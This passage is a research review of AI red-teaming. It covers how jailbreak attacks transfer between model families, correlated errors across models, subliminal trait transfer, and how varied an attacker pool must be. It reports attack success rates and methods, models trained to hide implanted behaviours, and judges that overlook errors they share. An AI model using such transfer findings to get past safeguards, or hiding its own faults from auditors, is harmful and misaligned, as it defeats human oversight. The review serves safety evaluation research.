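The attacks kept roughly a third to three-quarters of their original success on the larger Qwen models and almost none on GPT and Claude models. Hofer and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack is largely specific to a model family.

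#### Robust targets look like distant relatives

The models outside the Qwen family were also much harder to attack by any method. When GPT-5 wrote attacks and refined them directly against GPT-5, only 4.5% succeeded. Against Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded about half as often as GPT-5's attacks (23.0% versus 44.6% on the full set of 80 tasks). If the same ratio held with GPT-5 as the target, GCG attacks built on GPT-5 itself would succeed only about 2% of the time, and attacks built on a close relative would be unlikely to do better.

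Results from a single source model, like those from a single attacker, can't show whether attacks succeed because the target is generally weak or because it resembles the source. A low rate on GPT-5 could mean that GPT-5 has little in common with Qwen3-4B or that it resists almost everything. In this study, every relative was an open model and every outsider was a closed model from a leading laboratory, so the two groups differed in defences as well as family. A better test would include open models from other families as targets, along with attacks refined on those families. The Gemini result, though small, shows that attacks can work outside the source's family.

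### Attacks written in ordinary language

GCG usually produces strings of odd fragments, which might depend on details that only related models share. Persuasion or a misleading story could work on a wider range of models. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers that hold a conversation of up to five turns. All the attackers were copies of Qwen2.5 3B, trained separately against different models. Each copy adapted its messages to its target's replies, so a learned strategy carries over from one target to another, rather than a fixed text.

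These are the success rates on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with one conversation per request:

| Attacker trained against | Qwen2.5 7B as target | gpt-oss-20b as target | Llama 3.1 8B as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 44.9% | 22.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | 82.4% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 49.9% | 80.1% |

The attacker trained against Qwen2.5 7B also succeeded 71%, 67% and 64% of the time against three larger Qwen2.5 models, compared with 43% and 45% against the two models outside that family. He and colleagues take this as a sign that related models share some patterns in their safety behaviour.

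The same figures could also arise if Qwen models are simply easier to attack. Before any training, the attacker was already twice as successful against Qwen2.5 7B as against gpt-oss-20b and Llama. Training against Qwen2.5 7B then multiplied its odds of success by 2.6 on gpt-oss-20b and 2.8 on Llama. If the larger Qwen models started out as weak as the 7B model and training helped by the same factor, the attacker would succeed against them about 68% or 69% of the time with no family effect, which is close to what the researchers found. If the larger models were harder to attack at the start, part of the family advantage would remain. Results for the untrained attacker on those models would show which is the case.

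The table also shows that transfer can be very uneven. The attacker trained against Llama succeeded 89% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B, but the one trained against Qwen2.5 7B succeeded only 45% of the time against Llama. The similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this gap. He and colleagues suggest that attackers learn more general strategies from stronger targets, while training against a weaker one rewards methods that fail against other models.

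#### How the attacker trained

He and colleagues sometimes penalised the attacker during training whenever the target refused, and this mattered about as much as model family. The penalty helped the attacker against the model it trained on but made it worse at attacking others. Without the penalty, the Qwen-trained attacker's success rate against gpt-oss-20b rose from 41% to 66%, about as high as its rate against the larger Qwen models with the penalty. An attacker trained against Gemma 3 27B succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, 70% of the time without the penalty and 31% with it.

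Training against several unrelated models could also work better than training against a relative. He and colleagues trained one attacker against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the attacker trained against Gemma. Neither attacker had the refusal penalty.

| Attacker trained against | Gemini 2.5 Flash as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8% | 70.2% |
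| gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The second attacker did better even though its training included no Google models. Any advantage from training on a relative was smaller than the benefit of a better mix of training targets.

### A wider comparison with mixed results

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attacks built on one Qwen model also worked on 45 others. A specially trained version of Qwen2.5 14B wrote 169 attack prompts. A search on the standard Qwen2.5 14B then changed some of the wording and added a short string of optimised tokens, so the final attacks were only partly ordinary language. The figures here are averages over two versions of the search.

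The attacks succeeded less often on Qwen2.5 7B, one of the source model's closest relatives, than on several unrelated models. The success rate was 41.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 43.9% on Gemma 3 9B, 44.4% on Mistral 7B and 56.3% on Yi 6B. But it was 60.6% on Qwen3.5 9B, a newer member of the Qwen family. Across the full results, the average was 47.6% for the ten Qwen targets, 46.1% for the 26 open models from other families and 31.6% for the nine closed models.

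Those averages suggest that family made almost no difference, but they ignore how weak each target was to begin with. Wu and colleagues also ran the original prompts, before the search, on all the open models. Comparing the two sets of results gives a different picture:

| Open targets | Original prompts | After refinement on Qwen2.5 14B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Qwen models | 15.9% | 47.6% | 31.7 points |
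| 26 models from other families | 24.4% | 46.1% | 21.7 points |

The Qwen models were harder to attack at first, but refining the prompts on a related model removed that advantage. The same model wrote the prompts in both columns, so comparing the columns isolates the effect of refinement better than comparing only the final rates. The success rate rose 10 points more for the Qwen models than for the others, with a standard error of about 4 if each model counts as an independent case. Refinement multiplied the odds of success by 4.8 for the Qwen models and 2.7 for the others.

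The evidence for a family advantage is still modest. Attack success rates have more room to rise on models where they start low, whatever the family. Among targets where the original prompts succeeded less than 20% of the time, success rates rose by an average of 32 percentage points for nine Qwen models and 27 for nine unrelated ones. Wu and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether shared family causes transfer.

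Safety training can also make closely related models differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to attack. Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct have the same base model but different later training. The transferred attacks succeeded 58.9% of the time on Dolphin and 33.4% of the time on Mixtral Instruct, a gap far larger than any family effect in these results.

### Tests refined on one family

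Suppose a developer refines attacks on its own previous model and then uses them to compare its new model with a rival's. If the two models were equally safe, and the difference in odds in Wu and colleagues' results were entirely due to model family, a failure rate of 20% for the rival's model would correspond to about 31% for the developer's. The developer would underestimate its new model's safety relative to the rival's.

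A comparison based on these attacks can instead favour a developer's new model if the developer trained it to resist them, as OpenAI did with attacks from GPT-Red. The rival's model will not have had that training. Fixed benchmarks have a similar problem if their creators selected attacks that worked on particular development models.

Evaluators can avoid the influence of a source model by letting the attacker refine its attacks against each target separately, with the same number of attempts on each. This takes more compute and requires access to every target. If evaluators have to reuse fixed attacks, they can report which models the attacker refined them against and run the unrefined versions on every target as a baseline. Using source models from several families would also help show whether a target is generally weak or just similar to one source.

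A low transfer rate is poor evidence that a model is safe. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, fewer than 2% of the attacks built on Qwen3-4B worked on GPT-5. When GPT-5 wrote universal attacks and refined them against itself, at least one of four separately developed attacks succeeded on 30% of the tasks.

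## Do attackers and targets share blind spots?

Refining attacks separately against each target removes the influence of a source model, but it doesn't help if the attacker never generates the right kind of attack. An attacker might miss the very failures it shares with its target. Developers train models on overlapping web text, similar kinds of human feedback, and often text generated by other models. If this causes models to make the same mistakes, an attacker may classify a target's mistake as normal behaviour.

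An attacker could miss a fault it shares with the target because it never creates a situation that exposes the fault, or because it doesn't recognise the fault when it appears. Suppose both models have learned that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe. An attacker testing medical advice would have no reason to ask about that combination, and if the target recommended it anyway, the attacker wouldn't flag the answer. By contrast, a model that gives in to flattery may still recognise this as a failure, and can play a flattering user to test for it. Shared false beliefs therefore seem more likely to become blind spots than shared behavioural weaknesses.

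### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models on two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models) and Stanford University's HELM (71 models). On HELM, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

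They then estimated how much each shared feature added to agreement:

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, high accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer. Models from different developers can also be connected. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

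The comparison with random guessing exaggerates how much of this agreement comes from similarities between the models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even models with nothing in common. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the effect of accuracy. If the key were wrong for 3% of four-option questions, two unrelated models that are actually right 90% of the time would appear to agree on 73% of their shared errors, because most of those "errors" would be correct answers marked wrong. For two unrelated models that are right half the time, the figure would be 34%.

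#### Adjusting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the results. They then average over all questions. If every question has *n* options, chance agreement is

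*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*n* − 1)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. A similarity of 0 means that two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement.

For example, suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and are fully confident in every answer. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If both are right on 60 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 12, they agree on 72, so their similarity is (0.72 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.42. If they never chose the same wrong answer, their similarity would be 0.17. An older measure, error consistency, counts only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it would give 0.52 in both cases.

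Goel and colleagues applied their measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. Errors in the answer key should matter less here than on HELM, because the researchers chose tests on which even the best models made many mistakes.

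#### Forecasting errors

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each event was its estimate minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like one forecaster.

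These correlations are weak evidence of shared training, because each pair of errors is measured against the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters choose probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average. He suggests overlapping data, similar feedback training and similar architectures as possible causes, but his study couldn't separate them.

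### Does a different family help?

Models from different families make less correlated errors than models from the same family. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' results on each question averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. But a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean that two models miss fewer of the same things.

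Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families. They gave the models true and false claims and used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell whether each model treated a claim as true. They built the probes in two ways, from the difference between average activations for true and false claims (mass-mean) and by logistic regression:

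| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False claims both accepted, same family | False claims both accepted, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The correlation fell with both probes, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell slightly with one probe and rose slightly with the other. Two families had only one model each, and those models' below-average accuracy made pairs from different families look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues excluded those two models, pairing across families lowered joint mistakes by 0.9 points with the mass-mean probes and made no difference with the logistic ones. When they compared only models of similar size, pairing across families had no clear benefit with either probe.

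A formula explains why the benefit is small. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but it rises back to 9.8% if the model from the other family is wrong 26% of the time. An evaluator who replaces a strong checker from the same family with a weaker one from another family could therefore gain nothing. Individual pairs varied much more than families did, from 0.5% to 29%.

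Similarity in how models write may predict shared errors better than family does. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing pairs of answers. Two answers share patterns of wording and structure if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. Models whose answers shared fewer patterns chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on every test.

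### What makes models alike

Training small models on more of the same data generally makes their activations more similar. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by training pairs of image and text models and controlling the proportion of training examples that each pair shared. They didn't measure errors, though, and Wertheizer and colleagues found that similar activations don't reliably predict whether attacks will transfer between model families.

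*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* addresses the question more directly, because it measured which attacks worked. The researchers started with 75 models that other developers had pretrained to predict text, using 25 different collections of text and three separate runs per collection. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, which produced 150 models with one billion parameters each. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each model and counted a prompt as reliable if the model failed to refuse in at least 90% of attempts.

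| What two models share | Correlation between their non-refusal rates | Reliable jailbreaks that were also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a pretraining run made a large difference, but sharing only the data added very little. Repeating a run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, raised the correlation only to 0.844. The data accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed, but mattered much less for which prompts they failed on.

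This weakens the idea that shared web text gives models the same weaknesses. Models of different sizes in one family usually come from separate pretraining runs, so their shared data alone might not make them vulnerable to the same attacks. However, the data collections may have overlapped, and all 150 models had the same kind of safety training. These common factors may explain some of the similarity between models trained on different data. Larger models could also behave differently.

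*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why sharing a pretraining run matters. Suppose pretraining has an even chance of leaving a fault that makes a model fail a task 40% of the time, and models without the fault never fail. Each model then has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of failing, so two models from separate runs would both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Two models from the same run would either both have the fault or both lack it, so they would both fail 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of the time. Repeating only the later stages of training generally can't remove a blind spot that pretraining created.

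There is less evidence about shared feedback methods. Goel and colleagues found that errors were more alike among instruction-trained models, which fits the idea that similar feedback produces similar mistakes, but those models also differed in other ways. The jailbreak study repeated its comparison with a second set of safety data and found almost the same advantage for a shared run. It used each set separately, so this result doesn't show how much the same safety training makes models alike.

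### Traits that pass through generated text

A model trained on another model's writing can learn more than the text appears to contain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

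Newer studies have found transfer between different models, though it is usually much weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher that favored cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student trained on them named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

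In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as successful if the student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student. The comparison students were trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
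|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the animal. Transfer didn't require the same starting weights, data or architecture, but it was far stronger when the two models were identical.

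*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Researchers can often bring out a trait in a model by shifting its activations in one direction. That shift also makes the model better at predicting numbers written by a teacher model with the trait, so training a student model on those numbers shifts its activations in the same direction. The effect was most reliable when the numbers and the direction came from the same model, which suggests that part of the direction is specific to each model.

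Abilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student improved by 16.8 percentage points at counting letters after training on text from a better teacher with the same base model. The same text did not help a Nemotron student, which scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 81%.

Traits may spread further through ordinary language than through numbers. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, earlier work found that traits in natural-language text passed between model families. Filtering the text for obvious references may not prevent this. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for one animal paraphrased unrelated sentences. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for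 that animal by up to 19 points. The preference also passed on when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal.

None of these experiments tested whether a weakness to attack can spread in this way. The closest evidence is Angell and colleagues' imitation experiment, in which attacks transferred better after one model was trained on another's harmless answers. If vulnerabilities do spread through generated text, an attacker and a target from different developers could have the same ones because both trained on text from the same model.

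### From shared errors to missed failures

Models that judge other models' answers tend to overlook mistakes they share. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the right answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

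To separate this effect from general leniency, *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then had the same six check every wrong answer. Every checker was more likely to accept its own errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how readily each checker accepted errors and how convincing each model's errors were. The analysis looked for this bias only towards a model's own errors, so it doesn't show whether checkers also overlook those of related models.

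A checker from another family doesn't always do better. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a fact-checking system with a Qwen judge and found that using an auditor from the Gemma family did not reduce the number of errors the auditor and judge shared. The larger Qwen judge's errors were more similar to the Gemma judge's than to the smaller Qwen judge's.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An evaluator asks two models about a claim and its opposite, and if both models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that both models accepted in their text answers were false, and this method could prove an error in 2% to 11%. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one,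 because those answers are consistent.

#### Finding a fault is different from judging it

Unlike judges, which are given answers to assess, attackers have to decide what to look for. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) studied a task closer to an attacker's, in which models looked for errors in the same work. Two sessions of one model shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions of different models. Different models may therefore look in different places, though part of the gap could be due to some models finding more errors than others. The study didn't test whether reviewers missed the kinds of error they would make themselves.

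Attackers may be good at finding faults that resemble their own, rather than missing them, if they behave like language models that write software tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests written by language models were much better at catching faults in code from language models than in code from people. However, the human faults may also have been harder to find, which would produce the same pattern without any similarity between tester and target.

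A tester can also repeat a mistake that is already in its context. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had models write tests for them. The tests found 25% of the faults when the models worked only from the task description, but 14% when they had first produced the faulty code. The models' training was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the context.

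Attackers can also fail to recognise what they find. One of the AuditBench models becomes increasingly cheerful during a conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, summaries of Petri audits that described the rising enthusiasm, but it misidentified the behaviour as sycophancy. Access to Petri's results also changed which faults it found. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with them and 17 without them, but an implanted concern for animal welfare in only 37 with them and 60 without them. The main tests used only one investigator model, so they can't show whether its own faults affected what it missed.

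### An experiment with known faults

Studies of shared errors show that models often give the same wrong answers to questions that researchers chose. They don't show whether a model with a fault is less likely to search for that fault in another model. To find out, researchers would need to control the attacker's training and know in advance what is wrong with the target.

No published experiment appears to have varied the faults that an attacker model shares with its targets. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* controlled the targets' training but used a fixed set of prompts instead of an attacker model. He et al. trained copies of one attacker against different targets, which changed the copies' experience of attacking but not the faults they shared with the targets.

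AuditBench provides most of the necessary materials. It includes 14 hidden behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released the data they used to implant them in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B. Researchers could use that data to give attackers the same faults as targets:

1. Train several copies of one base model, each with a different fault, to act as attackers.
2. Train a matching set of targets with the same faults.
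3. Run every attacker against every target, with the same instructions, background material and number of turns, and don't tell the attacker which fault to look for.
4. Record whether the attacker created a situation in which the fault could appear, whether the fault appeared, and whether the attacker identified it.
5. Repeat the experiment with attackers and targets built on different base models.

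Suppose two of the faults produced these invented results:

| Attacker | Finds fault F | Finds fault G |
|---|---|---|
| Has fault F | 30% | 50% |
| Has fault G | 60% | 40% |

On average, the attackers find their own fault in 35% of audits and the other fault in 55%. Because the design is crossed, general differences between attackers and between faults cancel out. Researchers could use the records from step 4 to tell whether attackers failed to test for their own fault or failed to recognise it. If attackers found their own fault more often than the other one, sharing a fault with the target would be an advantage.

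The existing AuditBench models would make poor attackers because Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to admit their faults. An attacker with that training might notice the same fault in a target and avoid mentioning it. Researchers would need new versions without that training. They should also use different sets of examples to implant the fault in the attacker and the target, so that the attacker can't identify the fault just by recognising familiar wording.

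Implanted faults would test the link between shared errors and missed failures, but not whether ordinary training data creates such errors. To test that, researchers would need to pretrain attackers and targets on controlled collections of text. They would need several runs per collection because, in the jailbreak study, comparing two collections using only one model from each ranked their overall vulnerability in the wrong order in 23% of cases. Models with one billion parameters are probably too weak to conduct an audit, but a model with seven billion might be able to. In an earlier project, each pretraining run of that size took about 15,000 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, so three runs on each of two collections would take about 90,000 hours.

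## How varied an attacker pool needs to be

Without such an experiment, evaluators can't predict which attacker will share a given target's blind spots. They can use several attackers and hope that each finds some of what the others miss. How well this works depends on the number of attackers and how much their misses overlap.

### Coverage and added value

A pool covers a failure if at least one of its members finds it. Its coverage is the share of the target's failures in the union of everything its members find. The value of one more attacker is what it adds to that union, which can be very different from what it finds. In this invented example, a target has 100 known failures and attacker A finds 60 of them:

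| Candidate to add to A | Failures it finds | Already found by A | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second run of A | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| Attacker B | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Attacker C | 35 | 15 | 20 |

B succeeds much more often than C but adds less than running A again. A rerun is the right baseline because it costs about as much as a new attacker and can add a lot. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had language models each search a company's software twice for security flaws. An average run found 68% to 91% of what the same model found in two runs, so the second run added 10% to 47%.

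Coverage also depends on whether failures are counted by attack or by type. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) gave one highly tuned attacker 180 seconds and three simpler attackers 60 seconds each. The tuned attacker found more working attacks than the other three combined (five against three), but its attacks were all of one type, while theirs were of two. These numbers are too small to show which approach is better in general.

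The same distinction affects which defence looks best. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, recommends reporting coverage beside the attack success rate. Of the three defences it compared, PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, but MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities (18.8%, against 12.5% for PI-Guard). None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

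### Failures that every attacker misses

Suppose each attacker misses a share *m* of the target's failures, and the misses of any two attackers have a correlation of *r*. The earlier formula for errors that two models share then simplifies to the product of the miss rates plus the covariance of the misses:

P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

If each attacker misses 40% of failures, two independent attackers both miss 16%. With a correlation of 0.36, they both miss 24.6%.

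Larger pools require an assumption about the source of the correlation. The beta-binomial model assumes that some failures are harder to find than others. Each failure has its own chance of escaping an attacker, and these chances follow a beta distribution with an average of *m* and enough spread to produce the correlation *r*. For a failure of given difficulty, the attackers succeed or fail independently. The chance that all *k* attackers miss a failure is then the product, for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1, of

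(*m*(1 − *r*) + *i* · *r*) / (1 − *r* + *i* · *r*)

Each factor is the chance that the next attacker misses a failure that all the earlier ones missed. With *m* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.36, the first five factors are 40%, 62%, 72%, 78% and 82%. The fifth attacker finds 60% of all failures, but only 18% of those the first four missed.

| Attackers in the pool | All miss, if independent | All miss, *r* = 0.26 | All miss, *r* = 0.36 |
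|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 14.4% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.7% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.9% | 5.7% |

The two correlations are only illustrations. They come from models' errors about true and false claims, which had a correlation of 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. Attackers' misses could be more or less correlated.

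At these values, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 helps a pool of five about as much as adding two or three attackers. Better attackers would help more. If each missed 30% of failures instead of 40%, a pool of five with a correlation of 0.36 would miss 6.4%.

#### Why pairs of attackers can't reveal the limit

The beta-binomial model optimistically implies that a large enough pool would eventually find almost every failure. Suppose instead that all the attackers miss the same 19% or so of failures, and that each independently misses about 26% of the rest. Each attacker still misses 40% overall, and the correlation between any two attackers' misses is still 0.36. But five attackers now miss 19% of failures, compared with 11% under the beta-binomial model, and five hundred would still miss 19%. Evaluators can't distinguish between these two situations using only data on pairs of attackers.

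When attackers miss the same failures, a search also looks more complete than it is. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second. An evaluator could estimate the total number of failures in the same way, by multiplying the numbers that the two attackers found and dividing by the number that both found. If a target has 100 failures, each attacker finds 60, and the correlation between their finds is 0.36, then both find about 44.6. The estimated total is 60 × 60 / 44.6, or about 81. Together the attackers have found about 75 failures, which the evaluator would think was 93% of the total when it was 75%.

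### How much real models overlap

The best evidence on overlapping misses comes from software security, where researchers can start with known flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models as reviewers of 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a security flaw. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The four best models came from four different developers, and each found about three-quarters of the flaws.

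If the best four models had missed flaws independently, they would together have missed about one of the 265. All eight models together missed 23, so the best four missed at least that many. In the beta-binomial model, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.45 or more among the four, which is higher than either of the borrowed figures even though no two of the four models share a family.

Much of this correlation probably comes from the difficulty of the flaws, which changing model families can't reduce. Nearly every model found the easy flaws. On flaws that few others found, the best four models succeeded about half the time and the other four at most a fifth of the time. In 68% of misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation, so a reviewer that searched other files would not have helped.

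Some of the 23 may not be real misses. Claude Opus 5.5 alone judged all the answers, comparing them with reference explanations that another model had drafted. Yang and colleagues did not check every reference by hand, and a wrong reference would make all eight reviewers appear to miss the same flaw.

Galea Curmi and Wilde found less overlap. They ran 24 combinations of model and software on one codebase and confirmed 265 distinct flaws (coincidentally the same number as in the other study). The best combination found 60.4% of them in two runs, and 14.3% were found by only one model. Some cheap models found flaws that more expensive ones missed. The 265 include only flaws that at least one combination found, so the study can't show how many all 24 missed.

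By contrast, extra models added very little in *ExploitGym* (2026), where models try to turn a vulnerability into a working attack. An evaluator who used only the two strongest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, would have missed just four of the other models' 61 successes. The paper nonetheless describes the models as complementary. One possible reason for the difference is that models in *ExploitGym* are given the vulnerability to attack, while Galea Curmi and Wilde's models had to choose where to look. Auditors have to choose where to look too, so variety may matter more in audits than in tests with a fixed goal.

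### A reliable attacker can be a narrow one

Evaluators often choose the attacker with the highest success rate, but that attacker may not search the most widely. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* ran four models 100 times each against one computer with three vulnerable services. It recorded each run's path, the order in which the model moved between stages of the attack.

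| Attacker | Runs that broke into all three services | Different paths in 100 runs | Runs that read the exposed login details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 | 60 |

Gemini was the most reliable of these three attackers and took the fewest paths. It almost never opened the file of login details, which Qwen, the least reliable, read in 60 runs. Two Gemini runs would have about a 4% chance of reading that file at least once, compared with 61% for one Gemini run and one Qwen run.

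An attacker that takes more paths doesn't necessarily find more failures, since all 98 of GPT-4o-mini's paths led to the same three services. GPT-4o-mini also took about 24 steps per run, compared with Gemini's 16, which gave its paths more chances to differ. Qwen kept its whole conversation in memory while the others kept only the last few exchanges, so some of the differences between attackers may come from the software rather than the models.

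The fourth attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded fully in 61 runs and took 28 paths. Those figures aren't comparable with the other models' because Claude ran at a more random setting and server faults cut 39 of its runs short. An early draft mistook those faults for refusals and put Claude's refusal rate at 42%, which might have led an evaluator to leave it out of a pool needlessly. The corrected number of refusals is zero for all four models. Other instructions might have produced refusals, because these described the test as authorised and the software repeated this if a model refused at the start.

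#### Varied wording and high success

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, compared success with variety across a large collection of attack methods. They measured variety as the average distance between successful attack prompts, after converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A value near 0 means that the prompts are almost identical. They measured it only for attacks on GPT-5.2:

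| Method | Variety against GPT-5.2 | Success against GPT-5.2 | Success against Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 0.820 | 99.0% | 74.0% |
| X-Teaming | 0.795 | 75.5% | 47.5% |
| PAIR | 0.787 | 38.5% | 13.0% |
| Crescendo | 0.766 | 32.5% | 9.0% |
| Mousetrap | 0.174 | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| CipherChat | 0.055 | 14.5% | 32.5% |

Mousetrap and EvoSynth had nearly the same success rate against GPT-5.2, although Mousetrap's prompts were very similar to one another and EvoSynth's were varied. PAIR's prompts were almost as varied as EvoSynth's but succeeded far less often. Wang and colleagues recommend using varied methods to discover weaknesses and narrow ones to exploit known weaknesses.

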